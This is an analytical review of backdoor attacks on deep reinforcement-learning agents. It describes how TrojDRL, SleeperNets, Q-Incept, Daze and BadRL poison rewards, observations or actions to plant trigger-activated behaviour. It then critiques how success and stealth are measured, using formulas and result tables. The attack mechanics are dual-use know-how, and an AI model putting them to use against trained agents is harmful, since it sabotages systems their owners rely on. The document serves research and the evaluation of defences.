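# Measuring the success, stealth and cost of backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement-learning agents

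## What a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent is, and who has tested for one

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. An attacker who can tamper with the training can plant a backdoor, which some papers call a trojan, in that network. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the agent observes a chosen pattern, the trigger. Without the trigger, the agent should perform its task normally, so its owners have little reason to suspect anything.

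Researchers first planted backdoors in image classifiers, starting in 2017. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues gave an early demonstration on game-playing agents in *TrojDRL* (preprint 2019, conference paper 2020). They argued that agents are harder to attack because a classifier makes one isolated decision per image, while an agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects what it observes next. The attacker has to disrupt that series on demand while leaving ordinary play intact.

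### The agent and its task

An agent might be trained to play Breakout, the Atari game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. At each step the agent receives an observation, usually the last four frames in greyscale, since a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. It then picks one of four actions: do nothing, launch the ball, move left or move right. It receives a reward for breaking a brick, but most steps bring none. An episode is one complete play-through. Most papers in this field call the observation the "state", $s$.

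The discounted return adds up the rewards and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

According to Kiourti and colleagues, the ball hits the paddle roughly every 20 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a brick that breaks 20 steps from now counts for about 82% of its points.

An agent chooses actions according to its policy $\pi$, where $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ under that policy. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. The difference $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$ is the advantage of that action. If the ball is falling to the left of the paddle, "move left" has a positive advantage and "move right" a negative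 one. The states, actions, rewards, discount factor and rules for moving between states together form a Markov decision process $M$, and the aim of training is to find the policy with the highest value in $M$.

### The attacker's two aims

Kiourti and colleagues used a grey square of 3 by 3 pixels as their trigger and put it in the top left corner of the screen, where it should not affect play. Let $\delta(s)$ be state $s$ with the trigger added, and let $a^+$ be the target action, which the attacker wants the agent to take when it sees the trigger. If the target action is "move right", the paddle moves towards the right-hand wall whenever the square appears and eventually misses the ball.

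To get there, the attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training steps and alters what goes with it, so that the agent in effect learns to solve a different decision process, $M'$. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, wrote the two aims as

$$\text{success:}\quad \max_{M'}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,\,\pi^+}\left[\pi^+(\delta(s),a^+)\right]$$

$$\text{stealth:}\quad \min_{M'}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,\,\pi^+,\,\pi}\left[\,\left|V^{M}_{\pi^+}(s)-V^{M}_{\pi}(s)\right|\,\right]$$

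Here $\pi^+$ is the policy produced by poisoned training, $\pi$ is the policy produced by normal training, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over states and over training runs, because two runs never give quite the same policy. For Breakout, success is the probability that the agent moves right, averaged over all screens that show the square. Stealth means that the backdoored agent's expected return on screens without the square differs little, on average, from a normal agent's. The bars take the absolute value of the difference, so an agent that plays suspiciously well violates stealth just as much as one that plays badly.

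The formula for success does not include reward, so an agent whose paddle already rests against the right-hand wall can obey the trigger perfectly and lose no reward. Kiourti and colleagues had instead defined the attacker's goal in terms of returns. If $J(\pi,E)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the clean game $E$, and $\tilde E$ is the game with the trigger in it, the attacker wants a backdoored policy $\tilde\pi$ that makes $J(\pi,\tilde E)-J(\tilde\pi,\tilde E)$ as large as possible while keeping $|J(\pi,E)-J(\tilde\pi,E)|$ below a small bound. This definition also covers "untargeted" attacks, in which the trigger causes more or less random actions and there is no target action to count.

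They also required that the trigger make hardly any difference to a normally trained agent. Without this condition, nobody could tell a backdoor from ordinary fragility, since neural networks often fail on slightly altered inputs even when no attacker has tampered with their training. Rathbun and colleagues make the same distinction by requiring in their theory that triggered states never occur in clean play. In a bitcoin-trading task, they left the prices unchanged and added a separate on/off signal to the observation as the trigger. If the trigger had changed a price, one could argue that the target action (betting everything on a fall) had become the right response to the new information.

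The two aims do not conflict in principle, although Kiourti and colleagues called them competing. Rathbun and colleagues later constructed an $M'$ and proved that any optimal policy for it takes the target action with certainty in every triggered state and is also optimal for the original task in all other states. But the proof applies to an agent that reaches the optimum. A real agent gets only part of the way, with one network handling both triggered and clean screens, and how close it gets has to be measured in experiments.

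### Learning algorithms and test environments

Four families of learning algorithm come up in those experiments.

A deep Q-network (DQN) agent trains a network to estimate $Q$ for every action and takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it explores at random. It learns from past steps sampled at random from a store called a replay buffer. It can therefore use the same step in many updates, long after the policy that produced it has changed.

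A3C and A2C are closely related "actor-critic" methods, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates the value function. Both learn from short stretches of new play in several copies of the game at once, make actions with a positive advantage more likely, and then discard the data. A3C updates the shared network as soon as any copy is ready, while A2C waits for all the copies.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is also an actor-critic method that learns from fresh play. It trains on each batch several times before discarding it, and clips the updates to discourage the policy from moving far from the one that collected the data.

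TD3 is for continuous actions. Its actor outputs a single action, whereas A3C and PPO output probabilities. It has two critics and uses the lower of their value estimates. Like DQN, it learns from a replay buffer.

When an attacker alters finished episodes, DQN and TD3 store the altered steps in a long-lived replay buffer, while PPO uses them in its next update. Few studies have examined whether this difference affects how well the agent learns the backdoor.

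The environments differ as much as the algorithms. In Atari games, the agent interprets an image and chooses from a short list of actions. An attacker can place a trigger among thousands of pixels, and the target action is one item on the list. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which the agent controls a jointed body. Hopper is a single leg that has to hop forward without falling, Half Cheetah is a two-legged runner, and Reacher is an arm that has to touch a point. The agent observes a list of numbers, mainly joint positions and speeds, and its action is another list, with one number per motor that can take any value within a range.

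An agent will practically never hit an exact target in such a range. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, therefore replace the probability of the target action with a distance to be made small,

$$\min_{\pi^+}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^+(\delta(s))}\left[\,\lVert a^+-a\rVert_\infty\right],$$

where the double bars stand for the largest gap in any one motor. Their target action in MuJoCo is −1 on every motor, which makes the body fall over or stop moving. A list of joint angles has no idle corner for a grey square either, so they append one extra number to the observation as a flag. That is a convenient trigger for a laboratory comparison, and a good deal more artificial than a patch on a screen.

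### The main studies and what their attackers can touch

The attacker in TrojDRL sits between the game and the agent while the agent plays, which later papers call an inner-loop attack. The attacker adds the trigger at regular intervals, then sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 otherwise. The attack needs the penalty because if every action in a triggered state earned +1, the state would look valuable but no action would have an advantage over the others. When Kiourti and colleagues left out the −1, their attack on Breakout failed. A "weak" attacker alters only observations and rewards, as someone who had hacked the game simulator might. A "strong" attacker, such as a cloud provider that runs the training, can also override the agent's actions.

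SleeperNets is an outer-loop attack, meaning that it edits the record of an episode after the episode is over. Because the attacker knows how the episode went, they can estimate the later rewards that each triggered step led to and subtract them from that step's reward, so that only whether the agent obeyed the trigger counts. The attacker also adjusts the previous step's reward to keep the value of clean states unchanged. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that the altered rewards can grow without limit, so a victim who scans for outliers may notice them.

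In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) present Q-Incept, an attack that keeps every altered reward within the range already seen in the task. They explain why this limit makes an attack difficult with a toy game that has two opening moves. The target action ends the game at once, while the other move earns 1 point on every later step, for a discounted total of 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$. An attacker who can give the target action a reward of at most 1 can never make it the better choice. Q-Incept instead looks for steps where the agent did well, adds the trigger to the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. In the idealised version of the toy game, the target action is then credited with the 99 points plus its own bonus of 1.

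*Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes Daze, an attack in which the attacker publishes a modified simulator. If the trigger appears and the agent does not take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a few steps. This lowers the agent's score without the attacker changing any rewards. If the agent takes the chosen action, the simulator continues as though the trigger had not appeared.

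Papers from a single group disagree about how much access each attack needs. In 2024 Rathbun and colleagues held that editing finished episodes (an outer-loop attack) takes the same access to the training process as interfering during play (an inner-loop attack). The Daze paper, with the same lead author, describes outer-loop attacks as more invasive, often requiring malware that can read and write the memory of the victim's machine. The later view seems more plausible when the inner-loop attacker is a simulator that the victim installed willingly.

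*Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how four existing attacks (TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR) fare when the victim uses "plasticity interventions", changes to training that help a network keep learning, such as clipping its weights or resetting idle neurons. The experiments crossed the four attacks with 47 backdoor tasks, eight training set-ups, three seeds (independent training runs with different random numbers) and two moments of attack. The attacker either interferes while the owner trains the agent, or downloads a finished agent, trains the backdoor into it and republishes it.

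| Study | Year | Learning algorithm | Environments | Seeds | What the attacker may alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, Kiourti and colleagues | 2019–20 | A3C (parallel advantage actor-critic code) | 5 Atari games | Not stated | Observations and rewards during play; the strong attacker also actions |
| SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues | 2024 | PPO | 2 Atari games, Car Racing, Highway Merge, Safety Car, bitcoin trading | 3 | Recorded observations and rewards, after the episode |
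| Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues | 2025 | PPO | 4 Atari games, Highway Merge, Safety Car, a network-defence task | 5 | Recorded observations, actions and rewards, after the episode; rewards only within the range already seen |
| Daze, Rathbun and colleagues | 2026 | PPO; also TD3 and DQN | 4 Atari games, 3 MuJoCo tasks, 2 robot tasks | 5 | Observations and executed actions, during play; never rewards |
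| Plasticity interventions, Ma and colleagues | 2026 | PPO | 6 Gym control tasks, 3 PyBullet robot tasks | 3 | Observations and rewards, in some cases actions; during or after the owner's training |

PPO is the most common algorithm in the list, and Daze is the only entry with results on the standard MuJoCo tasks Hopper, Half Cheetah and Reacher. Ma and colleagues use tasks with the same names but run them in PyBullet, a different physics simulator, so the returns are not on the same scale. TrojDRL gives no seed count, so a reader cannot tell from the averages and spreads in its tables whether retraining the agent would give similar results.

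Four more attacks appear in the comparisons. BackdooRL (2021) targets games in which agents compete. According to Rathbun and colleagues, the attacker fully controls training and uses imitation learning to teach the agent a whole alternative policy that it follows when the trigger appears, so counting single target actions does not suit this attack well. BadRL (AAAI 2024) builds on TrojDRL. Rathbun and colleagues write that its attacker first trains a separate Q-network on the victim's task to find the states where the target action does most harm, and can also tune the trigger pattern if able to inspect the victim's network. According to Ma and colleagues, UNIDOOR (2025) searches for suitable backdoor rewards so that one method works across environments, and TooBadRL (2025) focuses on optimising the trigger.

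Two research groups wrote six of these nine studies. SleeperNets, Q-Incept and Daze come from Rathbun, Amato and Oprea at Northeastern University, and UNIDOOR, TooBadRL and the plasticity study share Oubo Ma and Shouling Ji of Zhejiang University as authors. In the plasticity study, the Zhejiang group runs SleeperNets on its own tasks, which makes it one of the few cases where researchers tested an attack they did not design.

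## Success measured by how often the agent takes the target action

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered observations on which the agent takes the target action. Most papers on backdoors in deep reinforcement-learning agents report it first.

An attacker who has tied a trigger to a single action can decide later how to use it. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car. If the backdoor switches on a whole alternative policy, such as driving to a hospital, an attacker who now wants the car to go to a supermarket has to retrain it. If each trigger produces one action, the attacker only has to show the triggers at different moments. This works only if the agent takes the target action nearly every time it sees the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) measures how often it does.

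The harm an attack causes depends on the task and the timing, not just on how often the agent takes the target action. Rathbun and colleagues point out that in the bitcoin-trading task, the agent can correct a bad bet the next day. It may therefore lose little money on a triggered day even if the backdoor works perfectly.

ASR also does not depend on an environment's reward scale, because it always runs from 0 to 100%. In Rathbun and colleagues' Daze experiments, normal agents averaged about 17,300 points on Q\*bert and −5.4 on Reacher. Losses on those two scales are not meaningfully comparable, and ratios of returns become hard to interpret when the returns are negative.

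ASR estimates the average of $\pi^+(\delta(s),a^+)$ over states, the same quantity used in the formal objective for attack success. SleeperNets proves that an optimal agent always takes the target action when it sees the trigger, so it predicts that ASR will reach 100%, which an experiment can check.

### How researchers measure it

For $N$ recorded observations $s_1,\dots,s_N$, the estimate is

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi^+(\delta(s_i),a^+).$$

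Rathbun and colleagues obtain it for SleeperNets as follows:

1. Let the backdoored agent play an episode without the trigger and record every observation.
2. Add the trigger to each recorded observation.
3. Give each altered observation to the policy and read off the probability of the target action.
4. Average these probabilities, then average the result over the training seeds.

The agent never carries out the actions in step 3, so obeying the trigger on one screen does not affect the next. A real attacker would trigger the agent while it plays. Kiourti and colleagues do this when they test how soon an agent loses a life, and researchers can also count obeyed triggers during such a run. After ten steps of "move right", the Breakout paddle is stuck against the wall while the ball falls on the other side. A competent agent rarely produces this screen in clean play, so it may not have learned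 to obey the trigger there. In TrojDRL, the attacker also alters only one training step in 4,000, at regular intervals, so the agent gets no practice with long triggered sequences. An ASR from a clean episode does not measure whether the agent would still obey under these conditions.

The clean-episode method has an advantage in tasks where taking the target action ends the episode quickly. If the target action makes Hopper fall over, a test during play covers only the few poses it passes through as it falls, while a recorded clean episode covers the whole hopping motion.

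A smaller choice is how the trigger enters the observation. In the image tasks, Rathbun and colleagues put a checkerboard on all four stacked frames at once. An attacker who can only make the pattern appear on the screen has to keep it there for four frames to produce the same observation.

The average also gives every state the same weight. BadRL poisons only the most harmful states. Highway Merge, where a car has to merge left, has very few of these, and BadRL scored an ASR of 0.2% there. Rathbun and colleagues reasonably conclude that it poisoned too seldom to work. But an average over all states would also be low for a backdoor that worked only in those few states, which might be all its attacker needed.

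ASR also depends on whether the agent samples its actions or always takes the most probable one, which researchers call acting greedily. Suppose the target action is "move right", and on a triggered screen the agent gives it a probability of 40% and each of the other three actions 20%. The score for that screen is 40% if the agent samples and 100% if it acts greedily. With 45% for "move right" and 55% for "move left", the scores are 45% and 0%. The SleeperNets formula averages probabilities. Ma and colleagues instead want the target action to be the most probable one, and their formula compares a single output with the target each time a trigger appears. The two methods give similar results when ASR is close to 100%, but they can differ widely in the middle of the range.

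### Scores in Atari and other tasks with discrete actions

Kiourti and colleagues found that agents with a targeted backdoor took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present, in all five Atari games they tested (Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Crazy Climber).

A success rate slightly below 100% matters if the attacker needs the agent to take the target action many steps in a row, such as the 20 or so between two paddle hits in Breakout. If the agent takes the target action with 99% probability at each triggered step, independently of the other steps, it does so at all 20 steps about 82% of the time. At 90% per step, this falls to 12%.

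Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on two Atari games and four other tasks. They compared it with the weak version of TrojDRL, which does not override the agent's actions, and a version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ASR over three seeds.

| Environment | Target action | SleeperNets | TrojDRL (weak) | BadRL (hand-made trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
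| Breakout | Move right | 100% ± 0% | 99.8% ± 0.1% | 99.3% ± 0.6% |
| Q\*bert | Move right | 100% ± 0% | 98.4% ± 0.5% | 47.2% ± 22.2% |
| Car Racing | Turn right | 100% ± 0% | 73.0% ± 46.7% | 44.1% ± 47.0% |
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 100% ± 0% | 57.2% ± 29.0% | 0.2% ± 0.1% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 100% ± 0% | 86.7% ± 3.3% | 70.6% ± 17.4% |
| Bitcoin trading | Bet everything on a fall | 100% ± 0% | 97.5% ± 0.5% | 38.8% ± 41.8% |

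All three attacks score above 99% on Breakout, so results on that game cannot be used to rank them. Their scores differ clearly on the other tasks, but the averages obscure large differences between runs. TrojDRL, for example, averages 73.0% on Car Racing over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.7%. Since no run can score above 100%, a standard deviation that large is possible only if two runs scored about 100% and the third about 19%. The backdoor worked in two agents and apparently failed in the third.

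SleeperNets also failed in this way in settings missing from the main table. In one bitcoin-trading setting it averaged 66.7% with a standard deviation of 57.7%, which means two runs reached 100% and one scored zero. Rathbun and colleagues tried several reward settings for each attack and put the best result in the main comparison. They chose from two settings each for TrojDRL and BadRL, and from at least six for SleeperNets. On Highway Merge, SleeperNets reached 100% with a reward constant (the size of the bonus for taking the target action) of 40, but its best average at constants of 5 and 10 was 99.3%.

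SleeperNets' advantage on Highway Merge is too large for the selection of settings that gave good results to explain. With a reward constant of 40 and the extra correction for later rewards switched off, so that all three attacks changed rewards by the same amount, SleeperNets still scored 100% against 57.2% for TrojDRL. Its perfect scores across the tasks are weaker evidence that the attack would work on every attempt, because they come from three runs per task in those selected settings.

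### What a normal agent would score

An agent without a backdoor also takes the target action some of the time, and the failed attacks in the SleeperNets experiments suggest how often. On Car Racing, TrojDRL scored 18.1% at its lower reward setting and BadRL 23.0% at its higher one, with little variation between seeds. On Highway Merge, with a poisoning budget of 0.5%, BadRL scored 0.1% and 0.2% at its two reward settings. These attacks probably failed equally badly, and the scores differ because a racing car often has to turn right, while a car that has to merge left has little reason to merge right.

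The remedy is to measure $b$, the rate at which a normally trained agent takes the target action on the same triggered observations, and to correct for it:

$$\text{corrected ASR}=\frac{\text{ASR}-b}{1-b}.$$

This correction is this reference's own, though it has the same form as the usual correction for guessing in multiple-choice tests. Suppose the backdoor takes control on a share $c$ of triggered screens, and on the rest the agent picks the target action at its usual rate $b$. Then $\text{ASR}=c+(1-c)b$, and solving for $c$ gives the formula. The formula assumes the backdoor is no more likely to take control on screens where the agent would have chosen the target action anyway.

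Suppose the target action in Breakout is moving right, and a normal agent takes it on 30% of the screens that show the grey square. A backdoored agent with a raw ASR of 30% then has a corrected score of 0, because the trigger has not made the action any more frequent. A raw score of 65% becomes (0.65 − 0.30)/0.70, or 50%. A raw score of 99% becomes 98.6%, so TrojDRL's results on Atari would hardly change. A raw score of 20% becomes −14%, which means the triggered agent takes the target action less often than a normal agent does.

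The correction matters most when there are few actions. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an ASR of 74.3% for its attack on an A2C agent in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. A normal agent has to push each way about half the time to keep the pole upright, so $b$ is about 50% and the corrected score is about 49%.

Li and colleagues' method of choosing triggers is another reason to measure $b$. They first train the agent on its normal task until its performance levels off. They then search for the input, and the value to give it, that push this clean policy most strongly towards the target action. Such a trigger could raise the rate of the target action before any backdoor training, and raw ASR would include that increase as if the backdoor had caused it. Researchers should therefore measure $b$ with the trigger present.

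The main SleeperNets comparison does not report $b$, and a table of Daze results lists the normal agent's ASR as "N/A". Measuring it would take little extra work, since the researchers had already trained normal agents to compare clean returns and would only need to show those agents the trigger.

Even a corrected attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure how well the agent does its normal task. An agent that takes the target action on every screen, triggered or not, has an ASR of 100% and is useless to its owner. Ma and colleagues tested a reward rule that adds 10 points whenever the agent takes the target action under the trigger. On Bipedal Walker, a two-legged walking task, the average ASR was 99.8%, but the agents' performance without the trigger fell to about half the normal level. Ma and colleagues argue that neither number means much without the other and combine the two in a harmonic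 mean, which is low whenever either is low. The combined score is useful for ranking attacks, but it can be the same for an unreliable backdoor in a good agent and a reliable one in a bad agent, so readers still need both figures.

### When the action is a list of numbers

In the MuJoCo tasks, where the target is −1 on every motor, researchers have to decide how near is near enough. For Daze, Rathbun and colleagues use

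$$\text{ASR}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\lVert a^+-\pi^+(\delta(s))\rVert_\infty\le 0.2\big]\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The action counts as a success if no single motor is more than 0.2 away from its target value. Motor commands in these tasks run from −1 to 1, so with a target of −1 every motor has to be between −1 and −0.8. For Hopper's three motors, (−0.95, −0.85, −0.90) is a success, since the largest gap is 0.15. The action (−1, −1, −0.75) is a failure because of its last motor, although the other two match exactly.

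The table shows the mean ASR over five seeds, with standard deviations. The TrojDRL and SleeperNets results are for versions that Rathbun and colleagues adapted to continuous actions.

| Task | Daze on TD3 | Daze on PPO | TrojDRL on PPO | SleeperNets on PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 99.5% ± 0.1% | 92.4% ± 1.1% | 20.3% ± 2.1% | 3.3% ± 1.9% |
| Hopper | 99.9% ± 0.1% | 94.1% ± 2.05% | 25.6% ± 3.9% | 7.5% ± 3.2% |
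| Reacher | 100% ± 0.0% | 98.5% ± 0.1% | 65.5% ± 1.3% | 0.0% ± 0.0% |

The near-perfect scores are for TD3 agents, while the comparison with other attacks uses PPO agents. The PPO figure for Hopper is also slightly uncertain. The main results give 94.1% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but the appendix gives 92.4% for the same settings and 94.1% at a rate of 0.5%. The difference is within the variation between seeds.

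Daze clearly works under this definition of success. The low scores of the other two attacks are harder to interpret, because both were designed for discrete actions. The adapted versions only make the altered reward depend on the distance from the target, and Rathbun and colleagues suggest that reward-based attacks may need a more original extension to work reliably with continuous actions.

Ma and colleagues set a much stricter limit. They add up the squared gaps over all motors, take the square root, and require the result to be at most 0.05. If each of Half Cheetah's six motors is off by 0.03, the total distance is about 0.073. The action fails their test, but it passes the Daze test easily, because the largest gap is only 0.03. Under the stricter rule, their own attack still averaged an ASR of 97.0% on the PyBullet version of Half Cheetah, while the reward rules of two earlier attacks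 scored zero. They attribute failures of this kind to target actions that the agent hardly ever tries: if it never comes close enough to earn the backdoor reward, it has nothing to learn from. (TrojDRL's reward rule reached 95.2% in the same test, which conflicts sharply with its 20.3% in the Daze comparison.)

The difference between sampled and greedy actions also matters in continuous control. A PPO agent usually outputs an average command for each motor and adds random noise. Suppose the average is −0.9 on all three Hopper motors, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the simulator treats anything below −1 as −1. The average command always passes the Daze test. A sampled command passes on any one motor about 84% of the time, and on all three together only about 60% of the time. A TD3 agent outputs a single command without noise at test time, so part of its lead over PPO could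 come from testing PPO with sampled commands. Rathbun and colleagues suggest instead that TD3 gets a less noisy training signal about the consequences of ignoring the trigger.

Chance successes are a smaller problem in continuous tasks than in Atari. The accepted range covers a tenth of each motor's scale, so an agent acting at random would satisfy the Daze test once in 100 tries on Reacher's two motors, once in 1,000 on Hopper and once in a million on Half Cheetah. But trained agents do not act at random, and they may do part of the target action without the trigger. In the "Waiter" task, in which a robot carries a ball on a plate to a table, the target action is to accelerate while turning left. When Rathbun and colleagues recorded a real robot's speeds with and without the trigger, it drove forward in both cases, and only the turning changed. The robot was already carrying out half of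 the target action without the trigger, which is a good reason to measure $b$ in continuous tasks as well.

### Attacks with no target action

The formula for ASR requires a target action $a^+$, which an untargeted attack doesn't have. Kiourti and colleagues carry out untargeted attacks by replacing the agent's action with a random one whenever the trigger appears in training, and giving a reward of +1 regardless of which action was chosen.

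Treating each action as the target in turn and averaging the scores would not help, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1. In a game with nine actions, such as Crazy Climber, the average is always one ninth, or about 11%, for both a normal agent and one whose backdoor works perfectly.

Comparing the full distribution of actions with and without the trigger could show that the agent's behaviour has changed, but the change need not be harmful. On Crazy Climber, Kiourti and colleagues found that the triggered agent favoured no single action, and that its choices were hard to distinguish from clean play without knowing what clean play should look like. They judged these attacks by how soon the agent lost a life and how few points it gained before then.

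## Success measured by how much reward the agent loses

Cui, Han and colleagues argue in *BadRL* that attack success rate (ASR) alone cannot measure success in reinforcement learning. Counting wrong answers is enough for an image classifier, but the harm from an agent's action depends on its consequences. They give the example of the opening of a Breakout game, where forcing an action is unlikely to make the agent fail. An attacker who used the trigger only there could have an ASR of 100% without harming the agent's performance.

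They put a number on the harm with the "attack value" of a state,

$$V_A(s)=Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^*(s,a^+),$$

where $\pi^*(s)$ is the best action in state $s$ and $Q^*$ is the expected return if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. While the Breakout ball is rising, a wrong move has an attack value near zero, because the paddle has time to come back. Just before the ball reaches the paddle, the same move can cost a life.

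If returns are plain sums of rewards, and the agent plays perfectly except when it obeys the trigger, a standard identity gives

$$\text{lost return}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{obeyed triggers}}V_A(s_t)\Big].$$

ASR weights every triggered observation equally, while lost return weights each one by how much the wrong action reduces the return at that point. BadRL's attacker chooses states with a high attack value for the trigger.

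### The control on a normal agent

Lost return has a weakness that Kiourti and colleagues anticipated in TrojDRL. Besides requiring the backdoored agent to play well without the trigger and badly with it, they required that the trigger hardly change the return of a normal agent $\pi$:

$$\left|J(\pi,E)-J(\pi,\tilde E)\right|<\varepsilon_2.$$

Here $E$ is the clean game, $\tilde E$ is the game with the trigger, and $\varepsilon_2$ is a small bound. If the trigger were a black square that covered the ball, every agent would lose points, backdoored or not, and a researcher who tested only the backdoored agent would wrongly attribute the whole loss to the backdoor.

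Kiourti and colleagues write that their grey square does not affect normal agents, but they don't show the data. The claim is plausible for nine pixels in a corner of the screen, but the same claim about a trigger that an attacker had optimised to change a network's output would need evidence.

### Time to failure and points gained

To measure the damage, Kiourti and colleagues start from a random moment in the game and add the trigger to every observation until the agent loses a life. They record how many observations this takes (the time to failure) and how many points the agent gains in that time. The table gives means and standard deviations for their strong targeted attack, in which the attacker can override actions during training.

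| Game | Time to failure, backdoored | Time to failure, normal | Points gained, backdoored | Points gained, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 ± 15 | 822 ± 300 | 1 ± 1 | 250 ± 147 |
| Q\*bert | 34 ± 26 | 570 ± 202 | 70 ± 147 | 7,890 ± 2,770 |
| Seaquest | 33 ± 6 | 274 ± 128 | 10 ± 10 | 220 ± 111 |
| Space Invaders | 75 ± 94 | 221 ± 257 | 2 ± 3 | 161 ± 230 |
| Crazy Climber | 423 ± 480 | 664 ± 479 | 0 ± 0 | 13,870 ± 11,562 |

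In Breakout, 24 observations span only slightly more than the time between two paddle hits, so the backdoored agent typically misses one of the first balls that come down.

The Crazy Climber result is much less clear from time to failure alone. The means differ by 241 observations, but both standard deviations are about 480, and the paper doesn't give the number of trials. The standard error of the difference would be about 214 with 10 trials per agent, so chance could easily explain the gap, but only about 68 with 100 trials, which would make chance an unlikely explanation. The points are far more informative. The triggered agent gained none, so it apparently stayed alive but stopped climbing.

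Points gained can also mislead because they depend on how long the agent survives. On Q\*bert, the weak version of the attack left the agent with an average of 658 points before it lost a life, against 7,890 for a normal agent. But it lasted only 35 observations, so it scored about 19 points per observation, compared with 14 for the normal agent. On these averages, which hide a large spread, the attacked agent scored at least as fast as the normal one but died sooner.

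Both measures also assume that the attacker can keep the trigger in view until the agent fails.

### Attack effectiveness rate and test-time sparsity

Cui and colleagues assume an attacker who shows the trigger only now and then. They report the attack effectiveness rate (AER), the share of a normally trained agent's return that is lost when the trigger is used on the backdoored agent. Written as a formula, their definition is

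$$\text{AER}=1-\frac{J(\tilde\pi,\tilde E)}{J(\pi,E)},$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the backdoored policy. If a normal agent averages 400 points and the backdoored agent averages 60 with the trigger in use, AER is 85%.

AER depends on how often the attacker shows the trigger, so Cui and colleagues also report test-time sparsity, the share of observations that carry it. A lower sparsity therefore means fewer triggers. They compared BadRL with a rerun of TrojDRL and with BadRL-CE, a variant that optimises the trigger by a different method. Each cell gives ASR, AER and sparsity in that order.

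| Game | BadRL | BadRL-CE | TrojDRL, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% / 100% / 4.69% | 100% / 59.29% / 2.63% | 99.40% / 87.75% / 12.47% |
| Breakout | 100% / 84.90% / 0.47% | 0.43% / 20.13% / 1.01% | 26.78% / 3.13% / 1.04% |
| Q\*bert | 100% / 75.88% / 0.99% | 100% / 58.05% / 0.73% | 35.29% / 5.35% / 2.02% |
| Space Invaders | 100% / 76.13% / 4.90% | 89.65% / 49.68% / 3.02% | 15.93% / 32.63% / 8.62% |

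On Breakout, BadRL cut the agent's return by 85% while placing the trigger in fewer than one in 200 observations. TrojDRL did far worse in Cui and colleagues' tests than in its original ones, probably because they used roughly a tenth of the original poisoning rate.

Ma and colleagues defend ASR by citing earlier research, including the BadRL paper, that they say found it to be positively correlated with the risk a backdoor poses. The table partly supports this, since the correlation between ASR and AER across its twelve results is about 0.85. But most of that correlation comes from the difference between attacks that worked and attacks that largely failed. Among the seven results with an ASR above 99%, AER ranges from 58% to 100%. Among the four with an ASR below 40%, the two with the lowest ASR have the highest AER.

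Pong is a clear case of high ASR with limited damage. BadRL and BadRL-CE both had an ASR of 100% there, but BadRL-CE reduced the agent's return by only 59%. It showed the trigger about half as often as BadRL did, and perhaps at less damaging moments.

TrojDRL on Space Invaders is the opposite case. The agent took the target action on 16% of triggered observations, about the rate expected from choosing at random among the game's six actions, but it still lost 33% of a normal agent's return. Its clean return was 95.5% of normal, which explains 4.5 points of the loss. The trigger might cause the rest by confusing the agent without producing the target action.

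Two entries fit the definition of AER badly. TrojDRL's agent on Q\*bert has a clean return of only 78% of normal, so it has lost 22% before the trigger appears. Yet its AER is 5%, which would mean it plays better with the trigger than without. The Breakout entry has the same problem on a smaller scale. Noise between runs could be the cause, or Cui and colleagues may have compared some triggered agents with those agents' clean return instead of the normal return.

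Other researchers also use these measures. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) reports ASR, AER and clean return, and treats AER as especially important because its attack aims to degrade the agent's performance. *CS-GBA* (2026), which presents an attack on agents that learn from a fixed dataset, measures return both when the trigger appears at regular intervals and when it appears in an unbroken burst. Testing both is useful because the same backdoor can have a different AER under each schedule.

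### Harm that the backdoor did not cause

On Breakout, BadRL-CE has an AER of 20% although the agent almost never took the target action. About 5 of those 20 points are clean return the agent had already lost. The other 15 could have little to do with a backdoor. Cui and colleagues describe BadRL-CE's way of optimising the trigger as equivalent to an evasion attack, which adds noise to an input to mislead an untampered network. A normal agent might therefore lose points under the same trigger, but they report no test of this.

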